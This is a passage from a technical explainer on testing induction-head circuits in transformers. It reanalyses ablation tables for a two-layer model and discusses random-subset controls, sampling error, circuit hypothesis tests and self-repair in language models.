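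That direction helps even though it isn't part of the textbook circuit. In the second layer, it compares the current token with the tokens at other positions, with a coefficient of −0.47. Because the coefficient is negative, the head attends less to positions that contain the current token. Those positions don't contain the partner that lookup has to copy, so more attention is left for the positions that do.

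A minimal circuit may therefore include more than the shortest list of steps that describes the algorithm. The four textbook directions explain how a network can do two lookups, but they reproduce only part of these networks' performance. The number of directions in a minimal circuit depends on how much loss the researcher accepts. With a lower limit, the search would stop earlier and keep more directions, and with a higher one it might delete the aiding directions too.

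When the search stops, deleting any one of the remaining directions would push the loss to the limit. Each is therefore necessary within the subset, but a smaller subset might still work. For example, the search can't delete two directions that cancel, because deleting either one first would raise the loss. If two directions can replace each other, the search keeps only one, and the random order can decide which. Seven directions have only 128 subsets, so a researcher could measure them all to see whether any smaller group does as well. To learn whether the trained network needs the seven, the researcher would have to knock them out and leave the other 1,421 directions and the remainder in place.

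## Reading a keep-only table row by row

For the two-layer model, Musat and colleagues chose subsets of α, β, γ and δ by hand rather than using a search. They rebuilt the trained network from each subset and measured each version's loss on the training task and its accuracy on the two probes.

| Directions kept | Training loss | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (trained network) | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
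| α, β, γ, δ | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| α, β | 4.38 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| α, γ | 3.99 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| β, γ | 7.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Musat and colleagues conclude that keeping only α, β and γ preserves in-context learning but destroys in-weights learning, while keeping only δ gives nearly perfect in-weights learning and no in-context learning. They also conclude that α, β and γ together implement the induction head, because removing any one of them from the kept set destroys in-context learning.

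We can use the formulas for the four directions to predict several of these scores and see which could have come out differently. The arithmetic below is not from the paper and, unless stated otherwise, assumes that token embeddings have length one and are orthogonal to each other.

Each accuracy is an average over eight fresh batches of probe sequences. If these batches contain 256 sequences, as in training, the sampling error is about 0.01. In that case, the ICL scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 are too close to rank, but the IWL scores of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10 differ by more than the sampling error.

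### The αβ row has only one possible loss

α and β determine where the two heads attend, and only the output matrix turns what they copy into logits. Without γ and δ, the rebuilt output matrix is zero. All 80 logits are then zero on every sequence, each token gets a probability of 1/80, and the loss is $\ln 80 = 4.38$.

A network can't produce an answer without an output matrix, so the loss would be 4.38 for any values of α and β, including random ones. The row confirms that the ablation code works, but it isn't evidence that γ belongs to the induction head in particular.

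The accuracies of 0.00 and 0.06 come from how the code breaks ties. When all the logits are equal, a typical program picks the first token in its list. If that token is one of the 16 common ones, it is the right answer on 1/16 of the IWL probe, which gives an accuracy of 0.06. Every answer on the ICL probe is rare, so the same token is never right there and the accuracy is 0.00. Breaking ties at random would give about 0.01 on both probes.

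### Without α or β, the network repeats the query

In the αγ row, β is zero, so the second head attends equally to all nine positions. γ reads only the tokens this head copies, not the first head's records, so α has no effect on the output and keeping γ alone would give the same scores.

With uniform attention, the query token has a logit of $2\gamma/9$ and the right answer has $\gamma/9$, so the network predicts the query token and its accuracy should be 0. The reported 0.05 probably comes from chance overlaps between the random embeddings of rare tokens, which sometimes give the right token the highest logit.

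In the βγ row, the loss is 7.47, far above the 4.38 of a uniform guess, so the network must often give a wrong token high probability. Without α, each record is an average of the tokens so far, and the second head attends more to positions whose record contains a large share of the query token.

| Where the query's pair is | Share at the query token's earlier position | Share at the answer's position | Share at the final position |
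|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| Positions 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Positions 5 and 6 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| Positions 7 and 8 | 1/7 | 1/8 | 2/9 |

The earlier position and the final position both hold the query token, and one of them has the largest share of attention in every row. So this network also repeats the query, and it gives the query a higher probability than the αγ network does because β now concentrates attention on the wrong positions. The β direction is useful in the full circuit, but it makes the network worse than guessing when another part is missing.

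Attending to the wrong token doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes networks with an "anti-induction" head, which attends only to the incorrect label of the two in the context. These networks copy both labels from the context and then subtract the incorrect one. In the small transformer, however, γ is positive, so the second head raises the probability of whatever it copies.

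### What δ encodes and how much it contributes

With only δ left, the memorised partner of a common query gets a logit of δ and every other token gets a logit of zero. The partner has the highest logit for any positive δ, whether 0.001 or 10. We can therefore infer from an accuracy of 0.99 that δ is positive, but almost nothing about its size.

The accuracy also depends on how Musat and colleagues defined the direction. They built the pattern $C$ from the list of true pairs, so it maps each common token to its correct partner. Training determines only one number, the coefficient on $C$. In an untrained network with random weights, that coefficient would be positive about half the time. When it is, keeping only that direction would give nearly perfect IWL accuracy, even though the network had learned nothing.

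The loss is more informative because it depends on the size of δ. About 10 per cent of training queries are common, and δ has no effect on the rest if rare embeddings don't overlap with common ones. The expected loss is then

$$0.9 \ln 80 + 0.1\left[\ln(e^{\delta} + 79) - \delta\right]$$

Setting this equal to 4.34 gives δ ≈ 0.43. Since the paper rounds the loss to two decimals, any δ from 0.38 to 0.48 would fit. With δ = 0.43, the correct partner gets probability 0.019, compared with 0.0125 for a uniform guess. If δ were 5, the accuracy would be about the same, but the loss would be 3.99.

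δ encodes the right partner for every common token, meaning that it favours that partner when nothing else affects the logits. Keep-only accuracy measures this but ignores how much δ adds to the partner's logit, which matters only in comparison with the logits from the rest of the network. A knockout test would measure that contribution.

The small estimate also affects how well the theory of Musat and colleagues describes this network. They prove that memory weakens the training signal for lookup. With $f_r$ for the fraction of rare tokens and $f_v$ for how often a common token precedes something other than its usual partner, memory multiplies the expected gradient for the lookup circuit by

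$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

A network that already answers common queries from memory gains nothing more from looking them up. For this model's data, $f_r = 0.9$ and $f_v = 0$, so the gradient falls by 10 per cent. But the proof has an error term proportional to $|\mathcal{V}|e^{-\delta}$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens, and this has to be close to zero. With 80 tokens and δ = 0.43, it is about 52. Memory this weak would leave the loss on common queries high, so looking them up would still help nearly as much.

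Musat and colleagues say that δ levels off well before α, β and γ have grown much. Accuracy on the IWL probe should rise early in any case, because a tiny positive δ is enough until lookup begins to compete. Once γ is large, the accuracy should fall, even if δ never shrinks. So a falling IWL score during training would not show that the network had forgotten the pairs.

### Estimating γ

The same approach gives an estimate of γ from the αγ row, where attention is uniform. For a sequence with eight different tokens, the loss is

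$$\ln\left(e^{2\gamma/9} + 7e^{\gamma/9} + 72\right) - \frac{\gamma}{9}$$

This equals 3.99 at γ ≈ 4.1 and again at γ ≈ 34, because increasing γ at first raises the right token's probability relative to the 72 tokens outside the prompt, and later mainly raises the query token's probability.

The lower value conflicts with the βγ row. For a given γ, the loss is at most $\ln(e^{\gamma} + 79)$, which occurs when the second head copies only one wrong token, so an average loss of 7.47 requires γ to be at least 7.4. With γ = 7.4, however, the formula for the αγ row predicts a loss of 3.71, not 3.99.

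The discrepancy probably comes from assuming that all embeddings are orthogonal. The theorem of Musat and colleagues assumes that rare embeddings are random vectors with the same mean and spread as the 16 common ones. If the embeddings in the experiment follow this assumption, two of them typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$, either positive or negative. The 72 tokens outside the prompt then have logits scattered around zero, and the ones above zero gain more probability than the ones below zero lose, which raises the loss in the αγ row.

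A rough calculation that treats the overlaps as normally distributed gives a loss within about 0.1 of 3.99 for every γ between 5 and 12, while γ = 34 no longer fits. The αγ row therefore hardly constrains γ. The βγ row still requires a value of about 7 or more, so γ is probably larger than the first estimate of 4. The overlaps would change the estimate of δ less, raising it to about 0.5, because they multiply a much smaller coefficient.

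Musat and colleagues plot all 28 coefficients, so these estimates can be compared with their plots. The estimates are logits, so for embeddings of a different length, each plotted coefficient first has to be multiplied by the squared length. The ratio of γ to δ doesn't depend on the length. If the estimates are right, the plotted γ should end up roughly 15 or more times as large as δ.

A ratio this large would explain why δ scores 0.99 alone while the intact network scores only 0.22. On the IWL probe, the second head still copies tokens from the prompt. Even if it spread its attention evenly over nine different tokens, γ = 7.4 would give each of them a logit of 0.82, nearly twice the 0.43 that the right answer gets from memory. If the head concentrated on one token, the gap would be much larger.

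The table supports this explanation without any estimates. Adding directions α, β and γ to δ lowers IWL accuracy from 0.99 in the δ row to 0.14 in the αβγδ row, so the lookup circuit is enough to hide the memorised answers.

### Is 0.22 evidence of memory?

Keeping only α, β and γ lowers the IWL score from 0.22 to 0.10, which Musat and colleagues describe as destroying in-weights learning. Keeping δ as well, but deleting the other 24 directions and the remainder $R$, lowers the score to 0.14, so deleting δ accounts for only 0.04 of the drop.

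The score of 0.10 for a network with no memory is also odd. With only α, β and γ, the highest logit should belong to a token in the prompt. If the memorised partner were never there, the score should be close to zero.

One possible explanation is that some shuffled contexts still contain the query's own pair by chance, although the paper describes the pair as absent. Lookup could then find the answer. If it succeeds on these sequences as often as on the ICL probe, about one sequence in eight would have to contain the pair ($0.10/0.75 \approx 0.13$). The scores of 0.00 in the αγ and βγ rows are consistent with this, because both networks repeat the query whether or not the pair is present. Counting the sequences that contain the pair would show whether this explanation is correct.

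If this explanation is correct, part of the intact network's 0.22 also comes from lookup. The rest could come from δ, from memory stored in $R$, or from random weights that occasionally stop the lookup circuit from winning. $R$ is a plausible place for additional memory because it contains the differences in strength between the pairs.

### How a part can recover more than 100 per cent

Researchers often express a keep-only result as recovery, the share of the full network's performance that the subset retains. For the loss, a natural zero point is the 4.38 of a uniform guess:

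$$\text{recovery} = \frac{4.38 - L_S}{4.38 - L_A}$$

where $L_S$ is the loss of the subset and $L_A$ the loss of the full network. For α, β and γ this is $3.35/2.97$, or 113 per cent. Measured by ICL accuracy, the same three directions recover $0.75/0.77$, or 97 per cent. For δ, the corresponding figure on the IWL probe is 450 per cent.

A recovery above 100 per cent means that the deleted weights were harming the score. For δ, the harmful weights include the lookup circuit, which helps on the training task and interferes only on this probe. Keeping only the four directions also lowers the loss, from 1.41 to 1.06. That result needs a different explanation, because training is supposed to lower the loss.

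Random noise in the weights could have this effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 5 and the 79 others have 0. The right token's probability is 0.65, and the loss is 0.43. If noise raises about half of the other logits by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, their average stays near zero, but the increases add more to the softmax sum than the decreases remove. The right token's probability drops to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. Accuracy doesn't change, because 5 is still the highest logit. This matches the table, where deleting 24 directions and $R$ clearly improves the loss and leaves ICL accuracy about the same.

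The trained weights seem likely to contain such noise. In the 2025 paper, Muşat and colleagues attribute some of the irregularity in their trained matrices to random starting weights and SGD. The newer model was trained for only 250 steps of plain SGD, which doesn't shrink unused weights.

Two training experiments also suggest that the other directions weren't needed. Muşat and colleagues trained their earlier model with only the three induction-head directions free to change, and the head formed slightly sooner than in ordinary training. They did the same with all four directions in the newer model, removing everything else after each step, and the abilities developed much as they did in the unconstrained network. However, a direction can be unnecessary for learning and still affect the finished network, so these experiments don't show what causes the 0.35 difference in loss.

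Small gains can also be due to chance. In the first five-layer network, the gain in accuracy from deleting only the remainder may come from one sequence out of 64.

Sampling error may also explain why adding δ to α, β and γ appears to raise the loss from 1.03 to 1.06. δ should help slightly on common queries, but by no more than about 0.04 on average, since only 10 per cent of queries are common. If Musat and colleagues drew new sequences for each row, an error of a few hundredths would be unsurprising. If they used the same sequences throughout, δ must do some harm elsewhere, perhaps because $C$ adds noise to the logits for rare queries whose embeddings overlap with those of common queries.

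A recovery of 113 per cent matches the full network no better than one of 87 per cent, and even a network with 97 per cent recovery by accuracy can disagree with it on many sequences. If two networks get 75 and 77 per cent of the same sequences right, both could be right on as many as 75 per cent of them or as few as 52 per cent. To measure how faithful α, β and γ are to the full network, researchers would need to compare each one's answers with the full network's, sequence by sequence, preferably including the probabilities.

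### The missing rows

The table has one row for the intact network and six for small subsets, but none for subsets of intermediate size. Most of the remaining questions could be answered with five more rows.

**All 28 directions, without the remainder.** This row would show which of the deleted weights raise the loss. A loss near 1.06 would mean that $R$ raises it, and a loss near 1.41 would mean that the other 24 directions do. The row would also show which of the two accounts for the drop in IWL accuracy from 0.22 to 0.14.

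If δ is the network's only memory, **removing δ from the full network** should lower IWL accuracy from 0.22 to the level lookup and chance can produce, perhaps 0.10. A much smaller fall would mean that $R$ also contains memory, or that the score of 0.22 never depended on memory. ICL accuracy should stay near 0.77.

Three rows show the full network with one direction deleted in each: α, β or γ. If ICL accuracy collapses in every row, the intact network needs all three directions. If accuracy survives one of the deletions, some other combination of weights can perform the same function as the deleted direction.

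Olsson and colleagues ran knockouts of this kind on whole heads in small attention-only models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* combines the two kinds of test by measuring the loss with different numbers of heads active, then again with the strongest head always switched off. The losses are higher without that head, and the comparison shows how much the weaker heads can do together. In the small transformer, a researcher could add the 28 directions one at a time, then repeat the process with γ always left out.

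Removing γ from the full network would also test the explanation for δ's low contribution. If the lookup circuit hides the memorised answers, IWL accuracy should rise well above 0.22. It might not get close to 0.99, because the random logits from $R$ and the other directions would still interfere with δ's output. If accuracy stayed near 0.22, those weights would be enough to mask a contribution of about 0.43, and the δ row would describe an ability that has little effect in the trained network even without the lookup circuit.

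## Controls with random subsets, fresh data and repeated training

An ICL accuracy of 0.75 for α, β and γ is well above the 0.25 that a network could reach by copying from random pairs. But that comparison doesn't show whether three other directions would do as well, whether the score would hold on new sequences, or whether a second training run would produce the same circuit.

### All 24,157 small subsets

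The 28 directions have 28 + 378 + 3,276 + 20,475 = 24,157 subsets of one to four directions. Musat and colleagues report six of them. Scoring every subset on 2,048 sequences from each probe would take about 100 million runs of a very small network, which a graphics card could finish in minutes.

The formulas for the directions predict much of the resulting distribution. About a quarter of the subsets (6,195) contain no output direction, so they score 0.00 and 0.06 on the two probes, just as α and β do. Only 26 subsets contain all of α, β and γ (the set itself and 25 sets with one more direction). If these three are the network's only way to do lookup, a few ICL scores should be near 0.75 and the rest near zero. A high score from a subset that lacks one of the three would be evidence of a second lookup circuit.

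Ranking αβγ among the 3,276 subsets of the same size is the natural way to place it in this distribution. If it comes first, a randomly chosen triple has a probability of 1/3,276, or about 0.0003, of doing as well. This is a weak baseline, though, because training hardly used 24 of the 28 directions, and 62 per cent of the triples consist entirely of those 24. Outranking those triples shows little more than that strong directions have more effect than weak ones. A harder comparison would use the 4 × 16 × 8 = 512 triples that take one direction from each trained matrix, and would give every triple the trained values of α, β and γ. The triples would then differ only in their patterns.

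Ranking δ among all the subsets would be misleading. Because δ reads only the query's embedding, the 1,351 subsets that contain δ and no other output direction all compute the same logits, and all should score 0.99 on the IWL probe. δ would therefore share first place with at least 5.6 per cent of the subsets, even if no other direction stores anything.

Untrained networks are a better comparison for δ. Its coefficient is positive in about half of them, so random weights would match the score of 0.99 about half the time. If ten training runs all gave a positive δ, the probability that ten untrained networks would do the same would be about 1/1,024. Comparing the size of δ with its spread across untrained networks could give strong evidence from a single run.

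### Random heads in larger models

Testing every subset soon becomes impossible. The five-layer networks have 1,428 directions and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ subsets of seven, so a researcher has to draw a random sample. If $r$ of $n$ random sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the chosen set were another random one. With $n$ random sets, it can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, however large the effect.

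Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ran this kind of control on eight small open language models. In each model he zeroed the output of the head with the highest induction score and measured the damage to in-context copying. He compared this with the damage from 24 random heads and from the feed-forward block (MLP) in the same layer. The last column gives the distance from the average random head, in standard deviations.

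| Model | Damage from the induction head | Damage from the MLP | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Ablating the induction head in Pythia-70M did three times as much damage as ablating the one in OPT-125M, but the damage was less than one standard deviation above the average for random heads in Pythia-70M. Without that comparison, Pythia-70M would have looked like one of the clearest successes. In OPT-125M, ablating random heads did little damage, so the smaller effect of ablating the induction head stood out.

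The effect was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each with a p-value of 0.04. That is the lowest value possible with 24 random heads, so an effect of 2.1 standard deviations gets the same p-value as one of 9.6. Saldaña Ulloa did not correct for running eight tests. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value of 0.00625 or lower and therefore at least 159 random heads. Five of the eight models have fewer than 160 heads in total, so no single-head test of this kind could meet that threshold in them. The results together are still hard to dismiss, because if the models were independent, three or more of the eight would reach 0.04 by chance only about 0.3 per cent of the time. However, models from the same family are not fully independent.

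Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the head in five models, and less in the three where removing the head had a significant effect. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute causally to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLPs. An MLP block is much larger than one head, so the damage from removing it should be compared with the damage from removing other MLP blocks.

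A control can also vary the task. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the top induction head from Pythia-160M, the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings barely changed, from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte, so the removal had not simply damaged the model in general.

This kind of comparison needs two scores that can change separately. In another experiment, Saldaña Ulloa tested whether ablations damage comprehension and production together, but he withdrew the result because both scores included the log-probability of the same target word. That shared term explained most of the variation in each score, so they would have moved together whatever he removed. Musat and colleagues' ICL and IWL probes avoid this problem because they use different sequences with different answers.

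The average effect of removing a random head may not be zero, since removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score used by Olsson and colleagues. A head whose removal leaves that score unchanged could therefore still matter more than a typical head.

Researchers also have to decide which heads a random control can include. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models. They then repeated the test with an equal number of random heads drawn only from the other heads, so the control removed no part of the circuit being tested. Without induction heads, the two smaller models predicted repeating patterns at chance level and the largest did much worse. Removing the random heads made little or no difference.

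Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, used matched random heads as a control when comparing models trained on different data. They added short copying exercises to the training text of some models, which made induction heads more active. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer did more harm than removing matched random heads, but models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop. Sabry and Belz infer that the copying exercises spread the function over more heads, making the strongest ones less essential. A head's induction score therefore doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

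### New sequences and new training runs

If each accuracy for the two-layer model comes from eight batches of 256 sequences, the standard error of the intact network's ICL score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{2048}} \approx 0.009$$

The score of 0.75 for α, β and γ has a standard error of about 0.010. If Musat and colleagues drew separate sequences for the two networks, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.013, so it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and could easily be chance.

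Running both networks on the same sequences can show whether the difference in their accuracy is more than chance. A difference of 0.02 means that the intact network gets 41 more sequences right. Suppose only the intact network is right on 51 sequences and only the other is right on 10. The gap is then more than five standard errors. If those counts are 430 and 389, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so judging the strength of the evidence requires comparing the networks' answers sequence by sequence.

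The standard error describes how much the score would change if the *same* network received new sequences. It contains no information about a network trained from different starting weights. With $k$ training runs and $n$ sequences per run, the standard error of the average accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracy between runs. The published ablations use one run, so they give no estimate of $\sigma$. If it were 0.05, a single run tested on 2,048 sequences would have a standard error of 0.051. A hundred times as many sequences would reduce this only to 0.050, while ten runs would reduce it to 0.016. Since the model trains in under a minute, more runs are cheap.

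A different seed can also change which circuit forms. A two-layer model with one head per layer has only one pair of heads that can form an induction head. In a three-layer model, the pair can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two matching directions in three-layer models, and found sharp boundaries between the values that led to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and those that led to the other two circuits. A direction's starting size did not reliably predict which circuit formed. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting value in a direction that it doesn't use, perhaps because that direction suppressed a competing circuit.

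A keep-only test on such a model could therefore succeed with one seed and fail with another, even if both networks use an induction head for lookup. Researchers need to repeat the training, choose the directions again in each run, and report how often each circuit appears.

Varying the data mix would be another test of the explanation, which predicts when each circuit should be missing. If all tokens are rare, there are no fixed pairs to learn, and δ should be as likely to be negative as positive. If all tokens are common and always precede their usual partners, memory can solve the whole task, and the theory gives little reason to expect α, β and γ to grow once memory is strong. Repeating pairs within a sequence should help lookup. Musat and colleagues prove that if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many more other pairs, the expected gradient for the lookup circuit is about $b$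 times as large. They tracked the coefficients under several data mixes, but the published ablation scores cover only one.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to label handwritten characters, repeating the training with four seeds when the labels were fixed and eight when the labels changed in every sequence. In the fixed-label experiments, they tested every checkpoint on the same 10,000 sequences per probe, which limits the sampling error to 0.005, and drew error bands from the variation between seeds. Four seeds are still few, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of four runs extends about 3.2 standard errors on each side, compared with 2.4 for eight runs.

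### Choosing and scoring on different data

A circuit looks better than it is if a researcher chooses it and scores it on the same data. Suppose adding any one of the 25 other directions to α, β and γ makes no difference, so all 25 larger sets have a true accuracy of 0.75. If each set is scored on its own 2,048 sequences, the highest score will be about 0.77 on average. The set with that score would seem to match the intact network by luck alone. Scoring all the sets on the same sequences would reduce this bias, because most of the sampling error would be the same for every set, but wouldn't necessarily remove it.

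A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how large the error can be. If a researcher scores $N$ subsets on $n$ independent sequences, then with 95 per cent confidence every measured accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For all 24,157 small subsets and 2,048 sequences, this is 0.058. Even the luckiest subset can't be far off, so a search of the two-layer model is fairly safe. For the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ subsets of seven directions in a five-layer network and 64 sequences, the limit is 0.60, which guarantees almost nothing. The actual bias is probably much smaller, because the greedy search tries only a tiny fraction of the subsets. But if the published accuracies come from the batch that guided the search, they need confirmation.

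The remedy is to choose the circuit first and then score it once on sequences that were not used to choose it. This is easy for synthetic tasks, because the program that generates the data can always produce more. Musat and colleagues chose α, β, γ and δ from the trained weights, so the probes were already fresh data. But these four directions came from the same network that the ablations tested, and a second training run would test whether they matter in general.

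New sequences from the same generator also share its peculiarities. Kapl and colleagues separated selection from testing more strictly for some of the heads in their language models. They ranked the heads on 29 tasks and measured the effect of removing them on 19 others, so a head couldn't score well just because it suited the tasks used to select it.

### Sets of heads that overlap

Removing a set of heads named after one function may damage an ability because some of those heads also serve the function another set is named after. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied this problem for induction heads and function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* A function-vector head passes on a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translating into French. Researchers find these heads by recording each head's average output on normal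 prompts, inserting that output into the model as it processes prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads. However, heads of each kind also scored fairly high on the measure used to identify the other, so two sets of heads can have almost no members in common and still share much of their function.

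To deal with the overlap, Kapl and colleagues excluded the top 2 per cent of heads by function-vector score before ranking the rest by induction score, and vice versa. They then replaced the outputs of between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads with averages. They compared a standard model with a "grown" one, which gains depth during training by duplicating layers, and a "looped" one, which applies some of its layers twice. In all three, which heads mattered more for in-context learning depended on the measure. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to answers based on a few examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to the drop in loss between early and late tokens, the measure that Olsson and colleagues use.

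Exclusive rankings separate only the top of each list. In the largest models, which have 576 heads, the exclusion covers 11 heads, while the largest ablation removes 115. A head that ranks twelfth on both lists can therefore be in both ablated sets. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the two sets of 115 would share about 20 heads.

Kapl and colleagues used three random control sets for the few-example score and 16 for the loss measure, so the lowest possible p-values are 0.25 and 0.06. Their plots show the average of the random sets with a band of one standard error. With 16 sets, the standard error is a quarter of the standard deviation, so about four in five random sets would fall outside the band if their scores were normally distributed. A result outside the band could therefore still be typical of a random set.

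In the two-layer transformer, no exclusion is necessary because the sets {α, β, γ} and {δ} share no direction, and in the output matrix γ and δ read from different parts of the residual stream.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these comparisons into five formal tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from known programs. The other four were in trained transformers: an induction circuit, the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, a circuit that picks a later year than the one in the prompt, and one that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

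| Test | Comparison | Trained circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | How often the circuit outscores the full model on single inputs, which should be about half the time | None |
| Independence | The scores left after a knockout and the full model's scores, which should be unrelated | Induction |
| Minimality | Damage from removing each edge, and from removing a random edge added to the circuit | Induction, Python |
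| Sufficiency | Faithfulness of the circuit and of random circuits | All four, with random circuits of 30 or 90 per cent of the model's size |
| Partial necessity | Damage from knocking out the circuit and from knocking out a random circuit of the same size | All four against random circuits from the rest of the model, all but Python against random circuits from the whole model |

Both compiled circuits passed the first three tests, which are strict. The trained circuits mostly failed these tests but clearly differed from random circuits. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the name-completion circuit, without making either circuit noticeably less faithful.

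A circuit passes a strict test when the data do not provide enough evidence against it, so passing is easier in a small experiment. The Bonferroni correction also makes the minimality test easier to pass, because it requires stronger evidence to call an edge unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests fail to detect a real difference.

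In the sufficiency test, by contrast, a circuit passes only with positive evidence. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and required 95 per cent confidence that the candidate was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of such circuits, which meant it had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

In the name-completion and later-year tasks, they found that knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when they replaced activations with ones from altered inputs, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that knockout damage isn't enough to judge a circuit. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) and Kapl and colleagues (2026) relied on simpler comparisons with random heads.

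In the two-layer transformer, α, β and γ might fail the equivalence test by outperforming the intact network. Their loss is 1.03, compared with 1.41 for the intact network, so they may give the right answer a higher probability on well over half the sequences. They should do better on the minimality test, because removing any one of them lowers ICL accuracy by at least 0.70. For comparison, one could add each of the 25 unused directions to the circuit, remove it again and record the change in accuracy.

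Shi and colleagues also compared how often random circuits match the candidate with how often they contain it. If the candidate is the only circuit for the task, the two frequencies should be about equal. A random subset of $k$ of the 28 directions contains α, β and γ with probability

$$\frac{k(k-1)(k-2)}{28 \times 27 \times 26}$$

The chance that a random subset of the 28 directions contains all of α, β and γ is about 1 per cent for subsets of 7, 11 per cent for 14 and 41 per cent for 21. A researcher could draw random subsets of each size and count how many do lookup. A higher frequency than these would be evidence of another lookup circuit among the 28 directions, and a lower one would mean that some of the other directions interfere with α, β and γ.

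## Wrong verdicts from backup components, unused pathways and rival circuits

Random controls and fresh data guard against chance results in an ablation test. The test can still give the wrong verdict if other components take over for the ablated one, if the ablation opens a route that the intact network doesn't use, or if a second circuit would pass the same test.

### Backups make a needed part look unneeded

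An attention head can help produce the right token by raising the token's logit directly or by supplying information that later layers use. Its direct effect is the part of the logit that comes straight from its output. Ablating the head removes this part and anything later layers computed from the head's output, so the logit should fall by at least the direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison for whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model. They used factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablating the layer lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer's direct effect on that logit.

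When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, and it is also known as self-repair. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Dropout therefore can't be the only reason that backups form.

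Whole layers are large units, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads on the kind of text the models were trained on. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement has none, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

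Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model compensated when the head was ablated. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Adding a fixed percentage to an ablation score therefore can't correct for self-repair.

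Some of the repair needs no reaction from later heads or neurons. Layer normalisation divides the final residual vector by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the factor shrinks to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

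Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling. They also attribute some self-repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and that cancel less when those components write less.

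The value that replaces an ablated head's output matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, the researchers looked at the 2 per cent of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

### Conditional co-ablation

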